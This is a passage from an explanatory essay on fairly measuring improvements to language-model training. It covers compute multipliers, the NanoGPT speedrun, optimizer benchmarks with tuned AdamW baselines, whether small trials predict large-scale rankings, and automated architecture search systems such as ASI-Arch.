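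The length of the test matters as much as the unit. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared optimizers on models with 124 million parameters, trained for different lengths of time. In the shortest runs with small batches, on 1 billion tokens, six newer optimizers beat AdamW, and D-Muon did best. In longer runs, AdamW rose to second place, behind AdEMAMix. D-Muon would therefore have won a test that used only short runs or set an easy target loss.

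### From a loss difference to a compute multiplier

A loss difference is hard to interpret on its own. Whether 0.015 is a lot depends on what it would cost to obtain the same improvement by simply spending more compute on the baseline, which is what the multiplier expresses. To calculate it, an evaluator trains the baseline at several compute budgets $C$ and fits a curve to the final losses:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}.$$

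Here $E$ is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows without limit, $A$ sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and $a$ sets how quickly it falls. Suppose that with compute $C$ the baseline reaches a loss of $L$ and the changed model reaches $L-d$. The baseline would need some larger amount $C'$ to get to $L-d$. The curve gives

$$L-E = A\,C^{-a} \quad\text{and}\quad L-E-d = A\,(C')^{-a}.$$

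Dividing one equation by the other removes $A$, and solving for the ratio of compute gives the multiplier:

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L-E}{L-E-d}\right)^{1/a}.$$

With $a$ = 0.15 and a gain of $d$ = 0.015, the change is worth $(1.5/1.485)^{1/0.15}$, or about 1.07, times the compute if the baseline's loss is 1.5 above the floor, and about 1.11 times if it is only 1.0 above. The evaluator has to infer the floor $E$ from the fit, because reaching it would take infinite compute, and quite different values of $E$ can fit the same handful of runs nearly equally well.

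The uncertainty grows with the size of the gain. In the gating experiments, the model without a gate had a loss of 1.796, and the gate on the weighted sum lowered it by 0.045. With $a$ = 0.15 again, the gate would be equivalent to 1.36 times the compute if the floor were 0.8, and 1.88 times if it were 1.3. These values of $a$ and $E$ are only illustrative, but they show that the same two measured losses can imply very different gains in efficiency.

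For small gains there is a way round the problem. The multiplier is then approximately

$$1 + \frac{d}{a(L-E)},$$

and $a(L-E)$ is just the steepness of the curve at the baseline's budget, which the evaluator can measure without knowing the floor. They train the baseline again with 10% more compute. In the two cases above, its loss would fall by about 0.021 or by about 0.014. A gain of 0.015 is clearly worth less than 10% more compute in the first case and slightly more in the second. Differences this small can also arise by chance, so the evaluator needs several seeds for each run.

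A multiplier measured at one budget may not apply at another. It stays constant only if the change lowers $A$ and leaves $E$ and $a$ unchanged. A change that makes the loss fall faster early on but raises the floor will have a multiplier above 1 at small budgets and below 1 at large ones.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a neural network to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Under the rules in its code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, the network must reach a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100s. The target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants may change the architecture, optimizer, batch size and low-level code, but not the streams of training and validation tokens. According to the essay *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a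 model in the main track may use at most 124 million parameters for any one token. Its total size can be much larger, and a recent record included a lookup table with 84.6 million rows, of which each token needs only a few.

To prevent a single lucky run from counting as a record, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. Their code must also beat the previous record when both run on the same hardware, and a maintainer checks the result. The same-hardware rule is necessary because the measured time for the same record can change. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the 21st record at 176 seconds, then at 179.8 seconds under a new timing method, and then at 180.8 seconds with a newer version of PyTorch. That total change of 4.8 seconds is larger than the next actual improvement, which was 1.4 seconds.

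Between May 2024 and March 2026, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over 77 records. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, classified all of them and found that the 31-fold speedup was roughly the product of three factors: 6.7 from ideas that entrants imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 from ideas they adapted, and 1.6 from ideas they invented. Switching to a newly released attention library alone gave a 30% speedup. The most influential invention was the Muon optimizer, which was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR also counted four records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. But The Decoder reports that when METR later tested six AI models, the apparent gains of two of them turned out to be noise.

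A change to the architecture can set a record even if it makes each step slower, as long as it saves enough steps. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, May 2026) describes adding a small learned gate to each head in most of the attention layers. With the gate, the model reached the target in 30 fewer steps, and the record fell by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds. The three students who set the record had tried dozens of other ideas that failed. A separate optimizer track, on which Prime Intellect has run AI agents, counts steps instead of seconds, so slower steps are not penalized there.

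The latest claim, from October 2026, shows how much a result can depend on what the timing excludes. Brunborg reports cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that occur only one to five times in that text, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints.

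Time to a fixed loss doesn't count the use of idle processors, so using them is a real gain by that measure. A comparison by tokens would look much less favourable, because the table draws on far more text than the model trains on. The result also makes the target loss of 3.28 a weaker sign of model quality. That loss once indicated a model about as good as the small GPT-2, but a model that reaches it by looking up continuations may be worse than GPT-2 at tasks where the table doesn't help, which the speedrun doesn't test. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* makes a similar criticism of earlier records, saying that the contest suffers from benchmark hacking and misses effects that depend on scale.

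But the speedrun has an unusually strong baseline. Every entrant has to beat the best code submitted so far, which dozens of people have tuned over more than two years. In a research paper, the people who propose a change usually tune the baseline themselves.

### The baseline is half of the measurement

All four metrics compare two runs, so a poorly tuned baseline increases the measured gain just as a good idea does. Tuning means choosing the hyperparameters, which are the settings the model doesn't learn. They include the learning rate (how large each adjustment to the parameters is), the warmup (how gradually the learning rate rises at the start), the weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the parameters) and the batch size (how much data the model processes between adjustments).

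Around 2020, two optimizers called LARS and LAMB had a reputation for making very large batches practical. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) noted that nobody had published a serious attempt to match the LARS results with a standard method. The paper tuned an older optimizer, Nesterov momentum, from scratch and compared it with the best published LARS recipe for training an image classifier with a batch size of 32,768 images. The target accuracy was 75.9%. Each optimizer had 50 runs of 2,512 steps, and both reached a median accuracy of 75.97%. LARS hit the target in 35 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, outperformed LAMB on a language model called BERT at batch sizes where LAMB's creators had said Adam couldn't match it.

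Comparing two optimizers under the same settings can still be unfair. In that study, Nado and colleagues tried two shapes of warmup with each optimizer. With a straight-line warmup, LARS reached 75.97% and Nesterov momentum 75.79%. With a curved one, LARS reached 75.69% and Nesterov momentum 75.92%. An evaluator who used the same warmup for both would have decided the winner by choosing its shape.

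They also described how MLPerf confirmed results at the time. An entrant submitted five runs, at least four of which had to reach the target, and could try as many sets of five as they liked. If each run of the LARS recipe succeeds 70% of the time, as 35 out of 50 suggests, a set of five qualifies about 53% of the time. An entrant could therefore expect this unreliable recipe to qualify within about two attempts.

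### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

Several recent papers claim that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet most large models are still trained with AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested whether these claims hold up under careful tuning. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which is commonly used to divide compute between model size and data.

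They equalised the tuning across optimizers in three phases. In the first, they tuned each optimizer at six combinations of model size and training length. They started near the settings its inventors recommended and varied one hyperparameter at a time over a fixed grid. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In the second phase, they identified the hyperparameters whose best values shift with scale and retuned only those at six further combinations. Muon had one such hyperparameter, the learning rate, while AdamW had four. In the third phase, they fitted formulas for how the best values shift and used them to set the hyperparameters of the largest models. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the formula's settings.

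To measure speedup, they fitted a curve of the same form as the one above to AdamW's loss, with tokens in place of compute. They then used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each optimizer's loss. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so the speedup is a compute multiplier, except that it leaves out any extra work the optimizer does per step.

Most of the claimed advantage disappeared. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3 made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as many that other papers had reported against that recipe. Even AdamW settings that were already reasonable could be improved. In one sweep, doubling the warmup and halving the batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. On the illustrative curves above, with $a$ = 0.15, that reduction is equivalent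 to using between 1.17 and 1.27 times the compute.

No optimizer achieved more than a 1.4-times speedup over the tuned AdamW. The best optimizers, such as Muon, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each separately, and their speedup averaged about 1.3 times on models of up to 520 million parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer would have distorted the ranking, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Doubling the learning rate from its best value was enough to erase the Soap optimizer's lead over Mars, another optimizer.

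An unnoticed flaw in the training setup can put even a carefully tuned baseline at a disadvantage. The paper that introduced the Sophia optimizer compared it with AdamW at a properly tuned learning rate, but the software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low learning rate. With fully shuffled text, Wen, Hall and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

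Comparisons made partway through training were also misleading. Training runs usually end with the learning rate being gradually lowered. The loss drops further during this phase, by an amount that differs between optimizers, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times. A setting such as weight decay can also speed up early progress but worsen the final result. A checkpoint halfway through a long run is therefore no substitute for a completed run of half the length.

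The advantage also shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and no longer clearly ahead of NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 67.15% for AdamW and 66.98% for Muon. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, although that is an extrapolation to nearly six times the largest size tested. Wen, Hall and colleagues also measured speed in tokens, so their speedups don't account for the extra work per step. Earlier papers had shown that this overhead can be kept below 10% for matrix-based optimizers. An overhead of 10% would leave most of the gain from a speedup of 1.4 times, but would cancel a speedup of 1.1 times.

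### When careful studies disagree

In a study of similar size, Semenov and colleagues also compared eleven optimizers, training 2,900 models in about 30,000 hours of processor time. One of the optimizers, AdamW, scales its adjustments by a running average of past squared gradients, and a number called $\beta_2$ controls how far back that average reaches. In long runs, the customary value of 0.95, which covers roughly the last 20 steps, gave worse results than 0.999, which covers roughly the last 1,000. Comparing a new optimizer with AdamW at 0.95 over a long run therefore gives the new one an unfair advantage.

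Rankings also depended on batch size. Lion, Mars and two other optimizers improved greatly when the batch grew from 16,000 to 131,000 tokens. In short runs with the larger batch, nearly every alternative beat AdamW. The original Muon did worse than AdamW with small batches, while D-Muon, which applies weight decay to all parameters, did much better.

The two studies disagree about which optimizer is best. Semenov and colleagues found Mars and AdEMAMix ahead of Muon, while Wen, Hall and colleagues found Muon ahead of Mars. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, since they used at least 400,000 tokens per batch and Semenov and colleagues used far fewer in their most thoroughly tuned experiments. Wen, Hall and colleagues also searched higher learning rates and tuned Muon's learning rate separately for different parts of the model. Their explanation comes from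 only one of the two teams and rests on what they call an initial investigation, but it is plausible because Semenov and colleagues also saw Mars improve with larger batches. If it is right, a claim that Muon is faster than Mars should specify the batch size.

### What a fair comparison must report

A reader can interpret a claimed gain only if the report gives the metric and lists everything held fixed: the model size, the training text, the number of tokens, the batch size, and, for any measure of time, the hardware and software. If the result is a compute multiplier, the report should include the fitted curve and show how the multiplier changes with other plausible floors. Ranganath adds peak memory, communication between machines and time per step, since an increase in any of them can offset a saving in tokens.

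The report should describe the tuning of the baseline in as much detail as that of the proposal: which hyperparameters the researchers searched, over what ranges, and with how many runs. Using the same hyperparameter values for both methods is not enough, and neither is giving them the same number of runs if one has four sensitive settings and the other has one. Wen, Hall and colleagues avoided these problems by tuning each method until no change to a single hyperparameter improved the result. Where that takes too much compute, researchers can at least check that their baseline matches the best published result for the same set-up.

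The losses should come from completed runs at more than one model size and training length, and be reported with their spread across seeds. To test a gate in an attention layer, for example, researchers would retune the learning rate with and without the gate, let both runs finish, and repeat the comparison on a larger model. If they tested only one size and reused existing settings, a gain could come from the gate or from a learning rate that happened to suit the gated model better than the baseline.

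## Whether small trials predict large-scale results

A laboratory that wants to compare a hundred changes to a large language model can't train a full-size model for each one, so it tests the changes on small models or in short runs and trains only the best few at full size. This works if the small trials rank the changes in roughly the same order as full training would. Researchers first faced this problem on a large scale when they began to automate the design of image-recognition networks.

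### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller outputs a sequence of choices that set the height, width and number of the filters (small windows that slide over the image) in each layer. A program then builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10, and measures its accuracy on another 5,000. An update then makes the controller more likely to repeat those choices if the network's accuracy beat the recent average, and less likely if it fell short.

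The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, gives the duration as three to four weeks, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 processor-days. The winning network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, close to the best human designs of the time. Even with this much computation, the search score was only a proxy, because Zoph and Le retuned the winner and trained it to convergence before measuring its final error.

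Other researchers soon looked for proxies that required less compute. The most obvious is to stop training early. Another is to use an easier task. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes searching on CIFAR-10 and moving the winning design to ImageNet, a far larger collection, which makes accuracy on CIFAR-10 a proxy for accuracy on ImageNet. To make designs portable, researchers searched for a small block of layers that they could repeat many times in the larger network.

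Weight sharing avoids training the candidates separately. Researchers train one large network that contains every candidate. To score a candidate, they switch off the rest of the network and measure accuracy. But the shared weights are a compromise between all the candidates that use them, so a design can score badly even though it would do well if trained separately.

Some scores can be computed in seconds without training the network. One such score measures how strongly the output of a network with random weights, on a single batch of images, responds to a change in each weight. These scores agree with the results of full training much better for some collections of architectures than for others, and the same is true of weight sharing.

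Random search, given the same options and budget, often came close to the elaborate search methods because people had already chosen mostly good options. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites several studies in which the set of options mattered at least as much as the search algorithm. Parameter count was also a strong baseline for the training-free scores, because the larger networks in these collections tended to be more accurate. A score that only reflects parameter count can't help an evaluator choose between two designs of the same size.

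In two systems from 2026, language models design the networks, but short training runs provide the scores. Jeong and colleagues have a language model propose complete networks. They train each one for 30% of the planned length, retrain the best eight in full, and keep the winner. The language model then divides this design into up to 20 slots with up to eight alternatives each, and a conventional search tries combinations. The whole process tests at most 320 networks, a fortieth of the number Zoph and Le tested. It beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, with one run per task.

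*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts without any design or fixed list of options. Like ASI-Arch, another automated system, it tests in stages, using short runs first and then training three finalists from scratch. It reaches an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10. Weight sharing doesn't suit this kind of search because it needs a fixed set of interchangeable parts, and a language model can write any code. Both systems retrain several finalists, which gives a good design a second chance if the short run ranked it slightly too low.

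### How much a short run reveals

Data from language models allow a direct check of whether short training runs predict the results of longer ones. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) re-tested published changes to the transformer. Paudel and Sheshappanavar cite this re-test under Narang's name. The researchers trained an ordinary transformer with 223 million parameters and 51 variants, most of them matched to it in parameters or operations. For each, they published the loss after 65,536 training steps, averaged over five runs, and the loss of a single run after 524,288 steps, eight times as many.

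Rank correlation measures how well the early losses predict the final order. Rank the $n$ models by each loss, and let $d$ be the difference between a model's two ranks. Apart from a small correction for ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation across these 52 models is 0.95, so an eighth of the training ranks them almost as well as all of it. The correlation is this high partly because some variants were so bad that any test would have exposed them. Using one set of parameters for every layer, for example, raised the early loss from 2.182 to 2.497. Among the 16 models with early losses between 2.179 and 2.207, including the ordinary transformer, the rank correlation is only about 0.4. An evaluator who has already eliminated the bad ideas is choosing within such a group, so 0.95 would greatly overstate $r$ in the selection formula.

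The rankings from the short runs were wrong in both directions. A mixture of softmaxes, which averages several predictions of the next token, rose from 30th place to joint 9th. It needs 47% more operations per step, so a lower loss doesn't make it more efficient. Transparent attention, which adds connections between distant layers, was 12th early on, slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer, and finished 30th.

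The final loss was itself a proxy for performance on useful tasks. Fedus and colleagues trained each model further on three such tasks and compared its scores with its perplexity. The strength of the rank correlation was 0.87 for a set of language-understanding tests, 0.80 for summarising news articles and 0.69 for answering factual questions.

### Successive halving

The short runs can vary in length. Successive halving starts with many very short runs, discards the worst candidates, gives the survivors more training, and repeats. The original version discards half of the candidates each time. The version below keeps a third and triples the training.

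| Round | Candidates | Units of training each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The five rounds take 405 units of training in total. Training all 81 candidates for 81 units each would take 6,561, about 16 times as much. If each survivor could continue from where it stopped, the five rounds would take only 297. This is often impossible with language models, because the learning rate has already dropped by the end of a run.

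The procedure discards the best candidate if it falls outside the top third at any cut. The first cut uses the weakest evidence, because each candidate has had only 1/81 of its full training. If first-round scores and final results are jointly normal with correlation $r$, the best of the 81 candidates fails the first cut about 38% of the time when $r$ is 0.3, 19% when it is 0.5, and 5% when it is 0.7. Later cuts use longer runs but have to separate candidates that are closer together.

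Keeping only the top third of the 52 transformers after an eighth of the training would have retained all eight of the best finishers but dropped the mixture of softmaxes. Successive halving is therefore a good way to remove clear failures. However, it can drop a proposal that starts slowly and overtakes the others late, and using more candidates or more seeds in the first round doesn't help with that.

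### When loss curves cross

A change can lose every affordable trial and still be better at full size. Suppose that two architectures share the same floor $E$, and that their reducible loss (the part above the floor) falls with compute $C$ as

$$L_A = 1.00\,C^{-0.10} \quad\text{and}\quad L_B = 1.10\,C^{-0.12}.$$

At $C$ = 1, architecture B is 10% worse than A, but its curve is steeper. The two curves meet where $C^{0.02}$ = 1.10, which is at $C$ = 1.10⁵⁰, or about 117. With A as the baseline, B's compute multiplier is $1.10^{-10}\,C^{0.2}$, which rises steadily as $C$ grows.

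| Compute $C$ | Reducible loss, A | Reducible loss, B | Compute multiplier of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.480 | 1.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.364 | 2.43 |

A trial at $C$ = 10 would suggest that B wastes almost 40% of its compute, but at $C$ = 10,000, A needs 2.4 times as much compute to match B. Running more seeds at $C$ = 10 would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong choice. The same curves also describe the opposite mistake, in which a laboratory adopts A because it did better in the small trial.

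In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, for the same number of steps. The table gives the validation loss of five of these architectures. The ordinary transformer has 16 million parameters at the tiny size and 2.9 billion at the largest.

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
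|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Transformer with gated linear units | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, which came from automated architecture search, starts 0.02 ahead of the ordinary transformer and ends 0.06 behind. The early lead could be luck, but a deficit at all four larger sizes is harder to attribute to chance. Gated linear units, which put a gate in the layers between the attention layers, start 0.12 ahead and end level. Part of that early lead comes from the tiny gated model's larger size of 26 million parameters. Lightweight convolutions, which replace attention with a sliding window, go from almost level to 0.26 behind. The Performer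 replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute. Going from base to large lowers its loss by only 0.07, half the ordinary transformer's improvement.

Even in this varied group, results from small models were informative about larger ones. Across seven architectures with both a small and an XL version, the rank correlation between losses at the two sizes is 0.82. The comparison leaves out an eighth, whose largest model Tay and colleagues consider badly scaled. The ordinary transformer rarely had the lowest loss at a given size, but it improved fastest with compute. The variants that changed it least scaled most like it.

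Models with the same loss can differ widely in ability. The large ordinary transformer, the XL Funnel Transformer (which shortens the text as it passes through the layers) and the XL MLP-Mixer (which partly replaces attention with fixed mixing) all have a loss of 1.61. After further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the ordinary transformer scored 78.3, the Funnel Transformer 68.0 and the MLP-Mixer 58.9. An evaluator comparing architectures this different needs a task score as well as a loss.

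### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how the compute multiplier changes with scale. It compared transformers with LSTMs, earlier recurrent networks that read text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A small trial would have shown that the transformer was better, but would have greatly underestimated its advantage at larger scale.

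They then removed several later improvements from the transformer, including its newer activation function, normalization and way of encoding word positions. The older version was less efficient by a roughly constant factor at every budget. A small trial can therefore measure refinements like these fairly well, but a change as basic as replacing recurrence with attention has to be tested at several scales. Tay and colleagues likewise found that small modifications preserve how a transformer scales.

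The figures for large models are much less certain, because no model in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the transformer's advantage to about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017, and to hundreds of times at those of 2023. They also found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Their finding that the advantage grows with scale doesn't depend on the extrapolation, because the multiplier more than tripled within the range they tested.

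Combining the results of separate small trials can also overstate the total gain. In their experiments, the separately measured gains of all the changes, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the changes together was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Two changes may fix the same weakness, so an evaluator who accepts ten proposals based on separate trials should also test them together.

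### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

Most laboratories choose between modest refinements of one transformer, where the differences are small. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 such refinements at 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every model with the same recipe, on the same 23 billion tokens of text, and with almost exactly the same number of operations per step. The main score was average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. To estimate how much this score varies by chance, they ran the baseline with three different seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

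Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline. With 19 comparisons, some of these results could be due to chance, and only two remained significant after a correction for this: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization steps. The running example from Qiu and colleagues, a gate on the attention output, was tested together with another change, QK-Norm. The pair scored 48.55%, compared with 48.82% for QK-Norm alone and 48.29% for the baseline. These differences are too small to show that the gate does harm, but the benefit that Qiu and colleagues measured in perplexity didn't appear in these benchmark scores.

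The researchers then trained 13 of the models, including the baseline, at 3 billion parameters. Each such run took about nine times as much processor time. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline in the smaller trial did so again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and two that had done serious damage did it again. The order of the seven was a different matter:

| Change | Rank at 1.2 billion | Rank at 3 billion |
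|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 1 | 6 |
| QK-Norm | 2 | 2 |
| Sandwich Norm | 3 | 5 |
| ReLU² | 4 | 7 |
| Selective Attention | 5 | 4 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | 6 | 1 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | 7 | 3 |

Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27, but the scores they publish give $1 - 6 \times 80/(7 \times 48) = -0.43$, where 80 is the sum of the squared rank differences in the table. With seven changes and one run of each at the larger size, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The trial at 1.2 billion parameters therefore gave no useful guidance on which of the seven would be best.

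Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small trial reliably shows whether a change helps, even if it can't rank the changes that do. The seven matches out of seven are weaker evidence for this than they appear, partly because all seven comparisons at 3 billion parameters use the same single baseline run. One unlucky seed in that run would make every change look better. The average gain rose from 0.5 to 1.2 points, which could be due to an unlucky baseline or a real effect of scale. The two harmful changes had lowered accuracy by 6 and 16 points, so the test included no mildly harmful change that might have appeared helpful at the larger scale.

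The count also leaves out HybridNorm. It was one of the two clear successes at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion its training broke down with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Two other changes also failed to train at the larger size. A small trial can't detect a failure that happens only in larger models, so a laboratory needs at least one intermediate-size run to check stability before the full-size one.

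### Fitting a trend across sizes

A common remedy is to run trials at several sizes and extend the trend. The evaluator trains the baseline and the changed model at several compute budgets, fits a curve to each model's losses, and compares the curves at the planned model's budget. A compute multiplier that stays constant across the trials is encouraging, but a shrinking one suggests that the gain may be smaller at full scale. This happened with the optimizers whose speedup over AdamW fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Ranganath treats such shrinkage as a general risk in optimizer research.

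The range of sizes matters more than the number of runs at each. Take architectures A and B again, and suppose the evaluator knows the floor and has trials at $C$ = 1 and $C$ = 10. The ratio of B's reducible loss to A's is 1.100 in the first trial and 1.050 in the second, from which the evaluator correctly predicts that the curves cross at $C$ = 117. If the second ratio is off by half a percent, the predicted crossing moves to 74 or 210, depending on the direction of the error. If the larger trial is at $C$ = 100 instead, the same error moves the crossing only to 92 or 154. An error of half a percent is realistic, because it corresponds to about 0.004 in loss here, and the five early runs of the ordinary transformer in Fedus and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 0.005.

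A precisely fitted trend can also be wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves to many training runs and derived a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, but the rule allotted too little to text. The "Chinchilla" study corrected it in 2022, and later work traced the error to the small size of the models, a way of counting parameters that left some out, and a warmup period of the same length for every run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the old rule at 2023 budgets would multiply the compute needed for a given loss by 3.7. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, so the error wasted much compute only when others extrapolated to larger scales.

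### Keeping the learning rate right as models widen

The warmup problem can occur with any setting whose best value changes with model size. If the evaluator doesn't adjust these settings, the larger trials compare badly tuned models, and the ranking can change for reasons unrelated to the proposals. The learning rate is usually the most important of these settings, and retuning it for a full-size model would require several full-size runs.

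The maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules that keeps the best learning rate roughly the same as a network gets wider. Its main idea follows from a single sum. One output of a layer with $n$ inputs is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

Suppose each input is about 1 in size. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum of $n$ terms grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Starting weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore keep the output $y$ near 1 in size at any width. In each training step, an optimizer like AdamW changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, in whichever direction moves the output the desired way. These changes add up instead of cancelling, so the output moves by about $n\eta$.

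With the usual rules, each step therefore has 16 times the effect in a network 16 times as wide, and a learning rate that worked well in the narrow network can make the wide one unstable. muP scales the learning rate of these layers in inverse proportion to their width, and has separate rules for the first and last layers. If the best value is 0.004 at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. The evaluator can then tune each proposal on a narrow model and use the scaled settings on a wide one.

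*σTransfer* (2026) applies the same idea to the prior precision, a setting in Bayesian methods that controls how strongly a network's parameters are held near their expected values. Under the standard rules, the best value drifted by a factor of about 1.6 with every doubling of width and never settled, so tuning on a small network was unreliable. The best value did converge under the muP-based method.

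Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0003, for their models with 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, although the widths were 2,048 and 3,072. muP would have lowered the rate for most layers of the larger models to 0.0002. That might have prevented some of the breakdowns in training, but it might not have helped HybridNorm, whose failure the researchers attribute to the larger model's extra layers (28 instead of 24). The basic muP rules cover only width. The best settings also depend on depth, batch size and the length of training, and a proposal that introduces a new kind of layer may need its own scaling rule.

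## Systems that propose, test and select architectures

A search loop repeatedly generates proposals, tests them and uses the results to generate the next ones. Zoph and Le's controller ran such a loop in 2016, but it could choose only among options that people had listed in advance. In newer loops, language models write the code for each proposal, so these loops can test any change that someone could program. They then keep or discard each change based on the results of small trials.

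### One cycle of ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch searches for alternatives to ordinary attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025, later revised), Xu, Liu and colleagues started the search from DeltaNet, a linear attention design by human researchers, and also used it as the baseline.

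Each cycle has six steps:

1. The system draws one parent design from the ten best so far and four reference designs from those ranked 11th to 50th. An AI agent called the Researcher reads summaries of them and writes a modified layer, together with the reason for the change.
2. A language model compares this reason with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. Further checks look for faulty code, excessive computation and access to later tokens. A rejected proposal goes back to the Researcher with comments.
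3. The Engineer, a second agent, trains a model with 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent repairs it from the error log. A monitor stops any run that is less than half as fast as the baseline or has a suspiciously low loss.
4. The Engineer tests the model on 500 questions from each benchmark and calculates a score called the fitness.
5. A third agent, the Analyzer, compares the results with those of the parent and other close relatives, and writes down which changes probably helped.
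6. The system stores the results and the analysis. It also searches some 150 notes on published papers for the three that best match the design's weaknesses, and passes them to the Researcher for the next cycle.

The system keeps the pool of 50 designs fixed for the first 200 trials so that early winners don't narrow the search too soon, then updates it after every 50 new results.

### A score that is one-third opinion

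The fitness gives equal weight to three terms:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right].$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in average benchmark accuracy. As in the gate's formula, $\sigma$ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, so one extreme result can't dominate. $J$ comes from an AI judge that rates each design from 1 to 10 on its complexity, computational efficiency, elegance and novelty. Xu and colleagues fixed DeltaNet's rating at 5 and that of Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, at 10. $J$ is the rating minus 1, divided by 9.

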